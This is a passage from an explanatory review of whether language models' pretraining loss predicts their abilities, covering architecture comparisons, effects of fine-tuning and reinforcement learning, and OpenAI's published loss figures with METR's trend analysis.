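The mixture-of-experts model scored about the same as plain transformers with similar loss. The 29.6-billion-parameter version is a poor test, since Tay's team warns that they scaled it badly. A smaller version with a loss of 1.56 scored 75.8 on SuperGLUE, while three dense models with losses of 1.55 or 1.56 scored between 74.3 and 79.7. The spread among the dense models shows how noisy these scores are, so a gap of two or three points between designs means little, but noise can't easily explain a gap of 20.

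The ranking of the designs by loss also changed with size. The smallest Evolved Transformer had a slightly lower loss than the smallest plain transformer (2.45 against 2.47), but the largest Evolved Transformer had a higher loss than the largest plain transformer (1.55 against 1.49). The loss of the Performer, which approximates attention to save compute, fell only from 2.23 to 2.16 when the model grew from about 220 to 740 million parameters, while the plain transformer's loss fell from 1.75 to 1.61.

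The shape of a transformer can matter too. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2021), in *Scale Efficiently*, compared a wide model with 12 layers and a narrower one with 32. The wide model had the better perplexity but scored 76.5 on SuperGLUE after fine-tuning, against 79.9 for the deeper one. They accept that a much larger model will nearly always beat a tiny one, but argue that developers usually choose between models of similar size, where perplexity was a poor guide.

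Loss appears to be a more reliable measure of ability when models differ only modestly in design. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compared transformers that normalize their internal values before each sublayer with transformers that do so afterwards, using models of 4 to 134 million parameters. On several tests that small models can partly pass, such as ARC-Easy, accuracy followed the same curve against loss for both designs. This agrees with Mayilvahanan and colleagues' finding that architecture barely changes how loss on one text relates to loss on another.

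A comparison at one size can still favor the wrong design, because small models are sensitive to their training settings. Lourie and colleagues found that only 7.9% of random settings brought a 4-million-parameter model within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% for a 134-million-parameter model. The post-normalization design was harder to tune, so a short search would have made it look worse than it is. When they extrapolated to much larger models, this design eventually did better if each design had its own estimated loss floor, but worse if both shared one.

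### Copying and looking things up

Mamba and other state-space models summarize earlier text in a state of fixed size. A transformer keeps information about every earlier token, so its memory grows with the text. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) compared Mamba with the Pythia transformers. Both families were trained on the Pile with the same tokenizer, and Mamba generally had slightly lower perplexity than Pythia models of similar size.

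Researchers gave Pythia and Mamba models an invented phone book and asked for one person's number. Once the book had about 70 entries, the smallest Pythia, with 410 million parameters, beat the largest Mamba, with 2.8 billion. It also beat that Mamba at copying passages of web text. When the researchers shuffled the words in each passage, even the largest Mamba failed every time at 300 tokens. On SQuAD, the two 2.8-billion-parameter models did about equally well on short paragraphs, but Mamba's scores fell faster as paragraphs got longer.

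The average loss can hide this weakness. Suppose that one token in a thousand can be predicted only by looking up something much earlier in the text, and that a transformer gives such tokens a probability of 0.9 while Mamba gives them 0.05. This advantage lowers the transformer's average loss by only about 0.003 nats relative to Mamba's. If Mamba gives the other tokens probabilities that are about 0.3% higher, the two losses are equal.

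The large Mamba models failed on texts that should have fitted in their state, so a small state doesn't seem to explain the weakness. Jelassi and colleagues prove that a model can't reliably copy random text containing more bits than its state can store, but a state of 1,000 numbers at 32 bits each could hold at least 2,000 random tokens.

If the question comes before the phone book, the model needs to remember only one entry. Jelassi and colleagues found that small state-space models could learn an artificial version of this task perfectly. *Beyond State Capacity* (Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) tested two pretrained Mamba models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on a phone book with the question first, and their accuracy still fell as the book got longer. Putting the word "target" next to the right entry more than doubled one model's accuracy on long books.

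Yarden and colleagues traced the failure to Mamba's gates, the values that control how much each new token changes the state. With the label, the model's internal values took one or two layers to indicate which entry mattered. Without it, they took nearly ten layers, and the gates took several more to respond. By then, the model had passed many of the layers where it needed to store the number. Weakening the gates on the digits of the right number brought accuracy close to zero, and strengthening them brought it close to 100%, which shows that Mamba had enough memory for the task but stored the wrong things.

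Mamba also forgets some kinds of text more than others. *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025) tried to reconstruct Mamba's input from its state and found that mathematical tokens, names of organizations and non-standard dialects of English were the hardest to recover. In *Understanding and Enhancing Mamba-Transformer Hybrids for Memory Recall and Language Modeling* (2025), further training on paraphrased text improved both recall and commonsense reasoning in a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba, with the gains leveling off at about 80 to 100 million tokens. Jelassi and colleagues recommend hybrid models, which add something like attention to a state-space model so that it can look back at its input.

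These results are compatible with those of Lourie and colleagues. Tests like ARC-Easy have short questions, so a model rarely needs to retrieve information from much earlier in the text. Two architectures with equal loss can get similar scores on many such tests and still differ greatly on a task with a long document.

### Models trained on another objective

Comparing losses makes even less sense when the models learned different prediction tasks. *TinyHelen's First Curriculum* (Yang, Kindratenko and Zhai, 2025) trained four small models, each with about 14 million parameters, on the same simplified text. The score below is the average over eight language tasks, each rescaled so that the study's worst model gets 0 and its best gets 1.

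| Model | What it predicts | Training loss | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Hidden tokens, from the text on both sides | 0.9 | 0.861 |
| LLaMA | The next token | 2.3 | 0.678 |
| Mamba | The next token | 2.3 | 0.590 |
| XLNet | Tokens in a shuffled order | 2.9 | 0.963 |

XLNet had the highest loss and the best score, but Yang and colleagues say that only the LLaMA and Mamba losses are comparable. LLaMA and Mamba had the same loss to one decimal place, but LLaMA scored higher, mostly on tasks that involve comparing two sentences. When the models trained on the original text, Mamba had a lower loss than LLaMA, 2.5 against 2.7, and still scored lower. Mamba's lower loss could partly reflect memorization, since there was so little training text.

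BERT's loss is low because its task is easier. Suppose every text in a language is either "A A" or "B B", with equal probability. A next-token model can't predict the first token better than chance, which gives a loss of 0.69 nats, but it can predict the second with certainty, so its average loss can't go below 0.35 nats per token. A model that predicts one hidden token from the text on both sides can always be correct, so its loss can be zero. The lower loss doesn't mean that it predicts the language better, since the choice between A and B is still just as unpredictable.

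Text-diffusion models start from hidden tokens and reveal them gradually, in any order. In principle, such a model does give each text a probability, which is the average of its probabilities over all the orders in which it could reveal the tokens. Its training objective, suitably weighted, averages the logarithms instead, and

−ln(average probability over orders) ≤ average over orders of (−ln probability)

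The left side is the true loss of the text, and the right side is the model's reported bound. They are equal only if the model gives the text the same probability in every order.

A diffusion model might give a two-token text a probability of 0.20 when it reveals the left token first and 0.05 when it reveals the right token first. The average is 0.125, so the true loss is 1.04 nats per token, but the reported loss is an upper bound of 1.15. A next-token model that gives the text a probability of 0.11 has a loss of 1.10, so it looks better than the diffusion model even though it gave the text a lower probability.

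Ten tokens have about 3.6 million possible orders, so nobody can compute the true loss by averaging over every order for text of any useful length. Averaging the probabilities over a random sample of orders before taking the logarithm gives a tighter bound on average, but it is still only a bound. The gap between the bound and the true loss can also differ between two diffusion models, so the one with the lower reported figure may not have the lower loss.

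## Whether loss predicts results after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Developers measure loss on base models, but people use post-trained models, and post-training can multiply a test score several times over. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised a one-billion-parameter model's score on the GSM8K word problems from about 2% to about 18%, even though the model had trained on only 4 billion tokens. Some base models gain much more from post-training than others, so the one with the lower loss may not stay ahead. Loss predicts the final result well when models differ widely in size and amount of training text, but it can rank them wrongly when they differ only in training settings.

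### What post-training changes

Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token training on a small set of example answers. It uses the same loss formula as pretraining, but the parameters change to fit the new text, and the model can lose some of what it learned earlier. Bansal and colleagues found that fine-tuning on mathematics solutions lowered their models' average scores on six benchmarks unrelated to mathematics by 4 to 8 percentage points, while reinforcement learning left those scores almost unchanged.

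Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers needs no example solutions. In a common version called GRPO, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and a program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then raises the probability of attempts that scored above the group's average and lowers the rest, in proportion to

(reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

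If two of eight attempts are right, the right ones get a normalized reward of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, every attempt's reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts gets at least one success in only about 8% of groups of eight.

Reinforcement learning depends on the base model sometimes succeeding. The coverage theorem gives a reason to expect that ordinary pretraining prepares a model for reinforcement learning, but it doesn't make the loss a good measure of how well prepared the model is.

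### The chess experiment

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, tested the link between loss and later results in chess, where training takes little compute and a program can check every move. They wrote human games as text, using four tokens per move and a vocabulary of 81. They pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on 200 million to 52 billion tokens. Held-out loss followed a Chinchilla-style formula with a floor of 0.41 nats.

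For the next stages, they used models of four sizes between 20 and 680 million parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 33,000 puzzles whose solutions listed possible continuations before choosing one, then applied reinforcement learning on other puzzles. The reward was 1 only if every move in the solution was right. This gave 36 combinations of model size, pretraining length and reinforcement learning. They scored these on puzzles of intermediate difficulty by pass@1, the chance of solving a puzzle in a single attempt.

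At 10²⁰ operations of reinforcement learning, the fitted relation was

score = 0.031 + 130 × e^(−12.85 L)

where L is the base model's held-out loss on human games. The curve accounts for 98% of the variation in scores. A similar curve for the score after fine-tuning, before any reinforcement learning, accounts for only 70%. These are the scores that the two curves give at three losses:

| Pretraining loss (nats per token) | Score after fine-tuning | Score after reinforcement learning |
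|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 6% | 14% |
| 0.50 | 10% | 24% |
| 0.45 | 17% | 43% |

However, the smaller models never used 10²⁰ operations of reinforcement learning. By the study's counting rule, 2,000 steps on the 50-million-parameter model use at most about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. For the smaller models, Shen and colleagues fitted a straight line to each run and extended it to get the values in the final column. Extending the line carries forward each run's rate of improvement, which may partly explain why the rank correlation between loss and score strengthened from −0.93 at 10¹⁶ operations to −0.99 at 10²⁰.

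Their full formula includes the rate of improvement:

score = f(L) + g × (log₁₀ C − 20)

Here f(L) is the curve above, C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, and g is the gain from each tenfold increase in C. Ten times as many pretraining tokens raised g by 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points, while ten times as many parameters raised it by 0.4 to 1.4, depending on which runs the fit included. Models pretrained on more tokens therefore scored higher after a given amount of reinforcement learning and improved faster.

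To test the formula, Shen and colleagues left out one run at a time, refitted the curves and predicted the missing run's scores throughout reinforcement learning. The typical error was 1.0 percentage point with the run's measured loss and 1.9 points with a loss forecast from model size and tokens. Leaving out every run of the largest size raised the error to 4.8 points, so extrapolating to larger models is riskier. The formula predicts the overall level of a run's scores better than how they change during training. With forecast losses, it was less accurate on more than half of the runs than predicting the run's average score throughout, partly because some runs barely improved.

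The link between reinforcement learning and loss looks different under pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For the larger chess models, reinforcement learning barely changed pass@16 and sometimes lowered it slightly, while more pretraining kept raising it. On hard puzzles, reinforcement learning raised the probability of some correct moves that the model had almost never chosen, but also of some wrong moves that it already chose often.

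### The check on a mathematics model

Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with a one-billion-parameter model of the OLMo 2 design, trained on 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical web pages. They took 14 copies of the model at points between 10 and 200 billion tokens and trained each briefly with a falling learning rate. They then fine-tuned the copies on about 860,000 worked solutions and applied up to 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Copies with lower pretraining loss again scored higher on 500 held-out problems after reinforcement learning, and the rate of improvement rose almost linearly with the logarithm of pretraining tokens.

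This is weaker evidence than the chess result because all 14 copies come from a single run of one model, while the chess models also varied in size.

Bansal and colleagues pretrained a one-billion-parameter model and a four-billion-parameter model on the same 50 billion tokens, which helps separate the effect of model size from that of the pretraining text. The larger model scored higher on MATH, a set of competition problems, both before and after reinforcement learning, but it gained no more from reinforcement learning than the smaller one. This agrees with the chess formula, in which size adds little to the rate of improvement when the number of tokens is fixed.

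They also pretrained the one-billion-parameter model on an extra 10 billion tokens, mostly of mathematics and reasoning. Its gains on MATH were much larger than those of either other model. A general held-out loss probably wouldn't reflect much of this advantage, because a model four times the size predicts almost all text better, while the extra data mainly helps with one kind of text.

### A worse loss and a better fine-tuned model

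The chess models differed in size and amount of training text but shared the same training recipe. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) kept size and text fixed and varied only weight decay, a setting that steadily pulls parameters towards zero and that many developers set to 0.1. They then fine-tuned the models on six sets of reasoning problems, covering subjects including mathematics, medicine and reading comprehension.

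| Model | Parameters | Tokens per parameter | Weight decay with the lowest loss | Weight decay with the best score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 design | 0.5 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama 2 design | 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama 2 design | 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 2 design | 1.5 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 2 design | 1.5 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

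In four of the five groups, the value that minimized held-out loss was lower than the one that gave the best fine-tuned model. The exception is weak evidence against this pattern, since Han and colleagues tried only three values for that model (0, 0.1 and 1.0).

The clearest reversal came from the model with 140 tokens per parameter, or 210 billion tokens in all. With weight decay of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0, its losses were 2.6088, 2.6208 and 2.7064. Both of the versions with higher loss did noticeably better after fine-tuning. The gap of 0.098 nats between the first and the last is large. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, a model of this size would fall behind by about that much if it trained on a quarter of the text. (The formula comes from a different corpus, so this is a rough guide.)

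The loss did reflect a real difference between the base models. Before fine-tuning, the three versions averaged 61%, 60% and 56% on five general benchmarks, and the versions with lower loss scored higher. Yet the version with the highest loss learned the reasoning tasks better than the version with the lowest. A developer who wanted a broadly capable model might still prefer a weight decay of 0.3 over 1.0, because 0.3 gave the best fine-tuned scores and lowered the general benchmark average by only about one point.

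Higher weight decay might also have helped only because some other setting was badly chosen. To test this, Han and colleagues varied the learning rate during pretraining, and the learning rate, weight decay and batch size during fine-tuning, in the 1.5-billion-parameter model at 20 tokens per parameter. Higher weight decay in pretraining still gave better fine-tuned models. Within each group, lower loss tended to go with better results, but no group had more than ten models, and in one analysis dropping a single model could change the sign of the correlation.

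Han and colleagues offer several possible explanations. With higher weight decay, a simple linear classifier could identify the sentiment or topic of a text more accurately from the model's internal values, so fine-tuning may have had less new structure to build. Models with higher weight decay also overfitted their training text less. They say these links are correlations, and that they tested only the effect of weight decay itself in a controlled comparison. Their tests stop at 4 billion parameters and don't include reinforcement learning.

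### When more pretraining hurts

More training text normally lowers the loss, but it can also make a model harder to fine-tune. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared saved copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. Two of the copies had been trained on 2.3 and 3 trillion tokens, both more than 1,900 tokens per parameter, while the Chinchilla rule recommends 20. The 3-trillion-token copy was the better base model on every benchmark tested. After both were fine-tuned to follow instructions, it scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token copy on AlpacaEval, which measures the quality of responses to instructions, and about 2% lower on the ARC science questions. Its fine-tuned results were close to those of a copy trained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

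They did not see this in a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 tokens per parameter. The harm also depended on the task. When they fine-tuned OLMo-1B to answer questions about images, its image scores kept improving with more pretraining, but its scores on some text benchmarks fell.

Checkpoints from one run differ in learning rate as well as in the amount of text they have seen. To remove the difference in learning rate, Springer and colleagues trained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters on between 4 and 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of each run. They then added random noise to the parameters and measured the loss on web text. The same amount of noise did more damage to models trained on more tokens. As pretraining got longer, loss after the noise first fell because the base model was improving,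 then rose as the growing damage outweighed the improvement. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate gave the same U-shaped curve.

Developers normally tune the fine-tuning learning rate, which can hide the harm from longer pretraining or replace it with another problem. When Springer and colleagues tuned it for each 30-million-parameter model, longer pretraining eventually worsened results on the fine-tuning task for two of six tasks, and worsened the loss on web text for four. With a smaller learning rate, models kept more of their earlier knowledge but learned less of the new task.

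A simplified network in the same paper shows how extra training can do this. The network learns the features of its data one at a time, from strongest to weakest. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ², but it also gives random noise another place to do harm, at a cost of 2dγ²σ, where d is the width of the network and γ is the size of the noise. The change in loss after the noise is therefore at least

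(2dγ² − σ) × σ

which is positive once σ falls below 2dγ². From then on, each new feature makes the disturbed model worse. Language models also seem to learn rarer and less valuable skills as training goes on, which makes the mechanism plausible for them, though a two-layer linear network is a long way from a transformer.

The learning rate schedule may also contribute. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* measured how much small random changes to the parameters altered the predictions of saved copies of five language models. This sensitivity, called sharpness, rose during training, which the paper attributes to the falling learning rate. Later copies also forgot more during fine-tuning. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that two changes to pretraining, a higher peak learning rate and an optimizer that seeks flat regions, made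 60-million-parameter models less sharp in the directions that fine-tuning moves them. These results fit those of Yano and colleagues, whose models trained with a constant learning rate had a higher loss but did better after fine-tuning.

### Scale and recipe

The chess study and the weight-decay study are consistent because loss varied for different reasons in each. The chess models all used the same architecture, optimizer settings and kind of text, so their loss depended almost entirely on size and number of tokens. Predicting scores from loss was therefore much like predicting them from scale, which varied enormously. In the weight-decay study, models in the same group had the same scale, so their loss could differ only because of the training recipe. The recipe also changed how easily the models learned afterwards, which loss doesn't measure.

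The overtraining result seems harder to reconcile because Springer and colleagues changed the amount of text, as the chess study did. But their extra text lowered the loss very little. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, going from 2.3 to 3 trillion tokens lowers a one-billion-parameter model's loss by about 0.006 nats, compared with about 0.08 for going from 20 to 40 billion. An improvement of 0.006 nats may be too small to outweigh a small increase in fragility, which an improvement of 0.08 can easily do.

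The form of post-training could matter too. Springer and colleagues didn't test reinforcement learning, which barely affected general benchmarks in Bansal and colleagues' experiments, so it is unclear whether reinforcement learning would avoid the harm from very long pretraining. The chess study offers only limited reassurance because it tested its models only on the kind of puzzle they had practiced, not on the other things they had learned in pretraining.

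### Measuring what the model can already do

Reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts to build on, so a developer can sample a model many times before training to check for them. Pass@64 gives information that pass@1 doesn't. Suppose two models each have a pass@1 of 2%. One always solves the same 2% of the problems and never solves the rest, so its pass@64 is also 2%. The other solves every problem on 2% of its attempts, so its pass@64 is about 73%. Reinforcement learning has something to reward on every problem for the second model, but on only 2% of the problems for the first.

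Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, compared such predictors on models of 8 and 12 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each base model with different amounts of data and numbers of passes over it, then ran reinforcement learning on the resulting models. The table gives the rank correlation between each prediction and the actual average score on seven mathematics benchmarks after reinforcement learning.

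| Predictor, measured after fine-tuning | Llama 3 8B | Mistral NeMo 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Held-out loss on worked solutions | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pass@64 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

Loss predicted the final scores about as well as pass@64 here, but this was the fine-tuned model's loss on reasoning examples, not the base model's loss on general text. Repeated passes over the same solutions raised both pass@1 and held-out loss, and models with higher loss then gained less from reinforcement learning. Comparing losses also required the same held-out examples for every model. When Kang and colleagues fine-tuned models on differently selected data, the losses were no longer comparable, but pass@64 still had rank correlations of 0.94 and 0.98 with the final scores.

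Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, separates the ability to solve a whole problem from the ability to carry out each of its steps. Qu used two simple operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Each test problem chains two to four operations and uses both kinds. Qu trained three models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures of single operations and chains, and then gave each the same reinforcement learning. These are the results for Qwen3 1.7B:

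| Training before reinforcement learning | Pass@64 before | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First operation only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both operations, no chains | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both operations and 100 mixed chains | 18% | 6% | 45% |
| Both operations and 300 mixed chains | 89% | 75% | 99% |

The model in the second row could perform each operation perfectly but never chained them correctly, and reinforcement learning didn't help it. A hundred examples of chains gave it enough successes to learn from. The model in the last row started far ahead and had less room to improve, so a high pass@64 before training predicts a high final score better than it predicts a large gain.

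Such a measurement can easily miss rare successes. Gemma 3 1B also had a pass@64 of zero on the test problems after learning both operations without chains, yet reinforcement learning raised its pass@1 to 48%. Qu found that the model had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, which was apparently enough for reinforcement learning to work. Qu also acknowledges that the experiments don't establish that testing the separate steps adds anything to testing whole solutions. Some models that failed the second operation on its own still used it correctly inside chains.

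Predicting gains on individual problems is harder. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) tested 18 post-trained versions of two 1.5-billion-parameter base models on up to 1,532 competition mathematics problems. Most of the versions came from other research groups. Among problems that the base model solved on no more than about 10% of attempts, versions of the same base model largely improved on the same ones. The overlap was much smaller between versions of different base models, with a correlation of 0.25 between their average gains, so which problems improve depends mostly on the base model.

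Duan then tried to predict the gains from measurements on the base model. One was the average log-probability per token that the base model gave to a correct solution, leaving out the least and most likely tokens. This is nearly the negative of the loss on that solution. Its rank correlation with the gain was only 0.26 for one base model and 0.18 for the other, and the correlation for the base model's own success rate was at most 0.29. Even the best predictor or combination, which included the success rate of a larger model, explained only 30% and 24% of the predictable variation in gains. For final scores, the figures were 54% and 58%, since a model that starts ahead on a problem tends to finish ahead. This also explains part of the chess study's success, because that study predicted final scores more accurately than rates of improvement.

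The best predictor of a new run's gains was the gains of an existing post-trained version of the same base model. The correlation was 0.52 for the first base model and 0.34 for the second, compared with 0.33 and 0.17 for all the other measurements combined. Duan suggests testing the base model and one existing post-trained version a few dozen times on each problem, then ranking the problems by gain. A developer with a new base model has no post-trained version to test and would first need to do at least one round of post-training.

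## Loss measurements published by OpenAI and Anthropic

Most of the evidence linking loss to ability comes from small models, because developers rarely publish the losses of their largest ones. OpenAI disclosed some information about GPT-4's loss when it released the model in 2023. In November 2026 it published losses for 13 of its models, and Anthropic published a loss curve less than two weeks later. Both companies were taking part in a debate over whether developers should use loss to set limits on AI development.

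### Forecasting GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a test of whether a developer can predict the loss of a very large model before training it. OpenAI trained small models using the method it planned for GPT-4, each with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It measured their final losses on code from its own codebase, excluded from the training data, then fitted a power law and extended it to GPT-4's compute. GPT-4's final loss fell on the curve. By comparison, the academic forecasts of loss and benchmark scores mostly extrapolate by a factor of 20 to 200.

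OpenAI had less success in forecasting what GPT-4 could do. It predicted GPT-4's pass rate on part of the programming test HumanEval from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. But on a task called Hindsight Neglect, which asks whether a bet was worth taking regardless of how it turned out, earlier models had done worse as they got larger, while GPT-4 did well, a reversal that could not be seen in the smooth loss curve.

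In 2023, a base model's loss was a reasonable guide to the finished model's performance. On the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams, GPT-4's base version averaged 73.7% and its post-trained version 74.0%. Post-training mostly taught the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The next year OpenAI released o1, which had learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. After that, a finished model could perform very differently from its base model.

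### Thirteen models on one test

Pachocki's post of 22 November 2026 gives the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models from GPT-3.5 onwards, measured on held-out code from the company's codebase. The table combines the levels in overfeed.news' short summary, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), with values for four other models from *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (2026), a self-published Chinese column by 极客慢生活 whose third decimal place may be unreliable. The middle column is the geometric average of the probabilities that a model at that loss assigns to the actual next token.

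| Loss (nats per token) | Average probability | Model or event |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.902 to 0.904 | 41% | GPT-4o, o1 and o3 |
| 0.876 | 42% | GPT-4.5 |
| 0.76 | 47% | A model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% | Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities |

The increase from 40% to 47% is per token, so it compounds with length. Over 100 tokens of code, about the length of a short function, a model with a loss of 0.76 assigns the real text roughly 3 million times as much probability as a model with a loss of 0.91.

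The losses fell unevenly. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. The decline resumes with GPT-5.3. GPT-5.5 has about the same loss as GPT-4.5, which came out a year earlier, so most of the fall to below 0.8 happened after GPT-5.5. An unreleased internal OpenAI model has an even lower loss.

Pachocki's link between 0.76 and mathematics is based on one series of models, and no observations yet support the forecast for 0.68 to 0.70. Like the threshold of 2.2 in Du and colleagues' experiments, 0.76 applies only to one tokenizer and test text, so another company's models could reach the same ability at a very different loss. The model at 0.76 had probably also received more reinforcement learning than its predecessors, and a chart of base-model losses can't separate the effect of that training from the effect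 of lower loss. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk for decades, as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale.

According to overfeed.news, Pachocki also wrote in the post that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, doesn't lower the model's perplexity. Reasoning can correct a model's answer to a mathematics problem without changing its loss on held-out code. The published numbers therefore measure a model's quality before it reasons.

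### A bend in February 2026

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham of METR plotted OpenAI's losses against the models' release dates and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. They left out the unreleased internal model. In their fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. At the later rate, a developer's loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months, though that rate can't continue forever because loss has a floor.

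The bend is much more reliable than the factor of seven. The later decline is about four to ten times as fast as the earlier one, depending on the fit, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish article on METR's work. The ratio varies this much because the earlier slope is so small. If the later slope stays at 0.156 nats a year, a ratio of four needs an earlier slope of 0.039 and a ratio of ten needs 0.016. Revising the earlier slope by one or two hundredths of a nat per year is therefore enough to change the ratio substantially.

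The earlier slope also averages two different periods. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out within a few months of each other, and then hardly changed until the end of 2025. A slope of 0.022 over a little more than three years adds up to a decline of about 0.07, so the drop between those two models could account for all of it. A fit that started at GPT-4 would have a flatter first line and a larger ratio.

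Thirteen points aren't many for estimating two slopes, a breakpoint and a starting level. The points also aren't fully independent, since the nearly identical losses of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 suggest that these models share a base model or have closely related ones. Release dates only roughly indicate when a model was pretrained, because a company can finish pretraining many months before release.

### A return to larger runs

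One explanation requires no new development in AI research. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on LessWrong, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years while its researchers kept finding improvements. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In this account, OpenAI could then scale up several times in quick succession because it had more chips than its earlier runs had needed. The timing is feasible, since GPT-6.2 came about five or six months after Spud and outside estimates suggest that a company's largest runs take three to four months. gw doesn't claim to know that this explanation is right, but calls it the hypothesis to beat and criticizes METR for leaving it out.

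The long plateau fits this account, because a company that keeps training base models of about the same scale with about the same recipe should get about the same loss each time. GPT-4.5 fits too, since Mowshowitz describes it as the larger model in those years and it is the one whose loss fell below 0.90.

The refitted Chinchilla formula gives a rough estimate of how much more compute the old recipe would have needed. The estimate depends on the loss floor for OpenAI's code, which is unknown, so the table gives estimates for three assumed values.

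| Assumed floor | Excess loss at 0.91 | Excess loss at 0.76 | Compute needed, relative to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 5× |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 13× |
| 0.6 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 41× |

The exponent comes from web text and much smaller models, so these multiples are only illustrations. OpenAI's gain need not have come entirely from bigger runs, because better recipes can supply factors of this size. Magic, for example, says its own recipe is 15 to 127 times ahead of its rivals', depending on the rival and the test text. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would separate the effect of larger runs from the effect of better recipes.

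If OpenAI was catching up on two years of postponed scaling, the decline in loss should slow once that work is done. If AI tools are now speeding up the research, the faster pace could last or increase. Pachocki thinks an "avalanche" of fundamental pretraining advances is conceivable as soon as 2027, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that this forecast includes AI contributing to the discoveries.

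### A small test set and a new tokenizer

The bend could also come partly from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the chart's shape is an artifact, and that OpenAI admits its held-out set is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the bend.

Random noise is unlikely to explain the fall of more than 0.1 nats since GPT-4. Suppose the gap between two models' losses on a single token has a standard deviation of 0.5 nats. With 10,000 independent tokens, the measured average gap would have a standard error of 0.005 nats, which is far smaller than that fall but large enough to obscure the differences among GPT-4o, o1 and o3. Tokens from the same file aren't independent, so a real test set would need to be several times larger to reach the same precision.

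A systematic error could be much larger, since every token in the test comes from one company's code. Raschka lists the share of code in the training mix among the choices that laboratories still work on. If OpenAI raised that share in 2026, its models would predict code better without improving equally on other text, and the chart would exaggerate their general progress. Tan and colleagues found this kind of split between models of similar size, with Llama ahead on news and Qwen ahead on C++. Leakage would have a similar effect, because newer models are more likely to have been trained on any open-source libraries in the test set. Measuring loss on a few other kinds of text, such as news and recent research papers, would show how much of the bend is specific to code.

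The change of tokenizer has a more predictable effect. OpenAI used the cl100k tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then moved to o200k for GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer has about twice as many entries, so it tends to cut text into fewer, longer tokens, which raises the loss per token. Suppose it cuts the test code into 5% fewer tokens. GPT-4o's 0.903 would then be equivalent to about 0.86 in GPT-4's tokens, and the real improvement between the two models would be 0.05 nats instead of less than 0.01. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, the tokenizer change accounts for part of the plateau after GPT-4. The earlier slope would then be steeper by one or two hundredths of a nat a year, enough to bring the ratio down from seven towards four. But the switch happened in 2024, so it can't have caused the drop in 2026. Reporting every loss in bits per byte would remove most of the problem.

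### Capability scores without a bend

If loss measures something important about a model, a sudden change in its trend should also appear in measures of what models can do. METR looked for such a change in two indices: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score per model, and METR's own index, the MCI. Neither trend changed when the trend in OpenAI's loss did.

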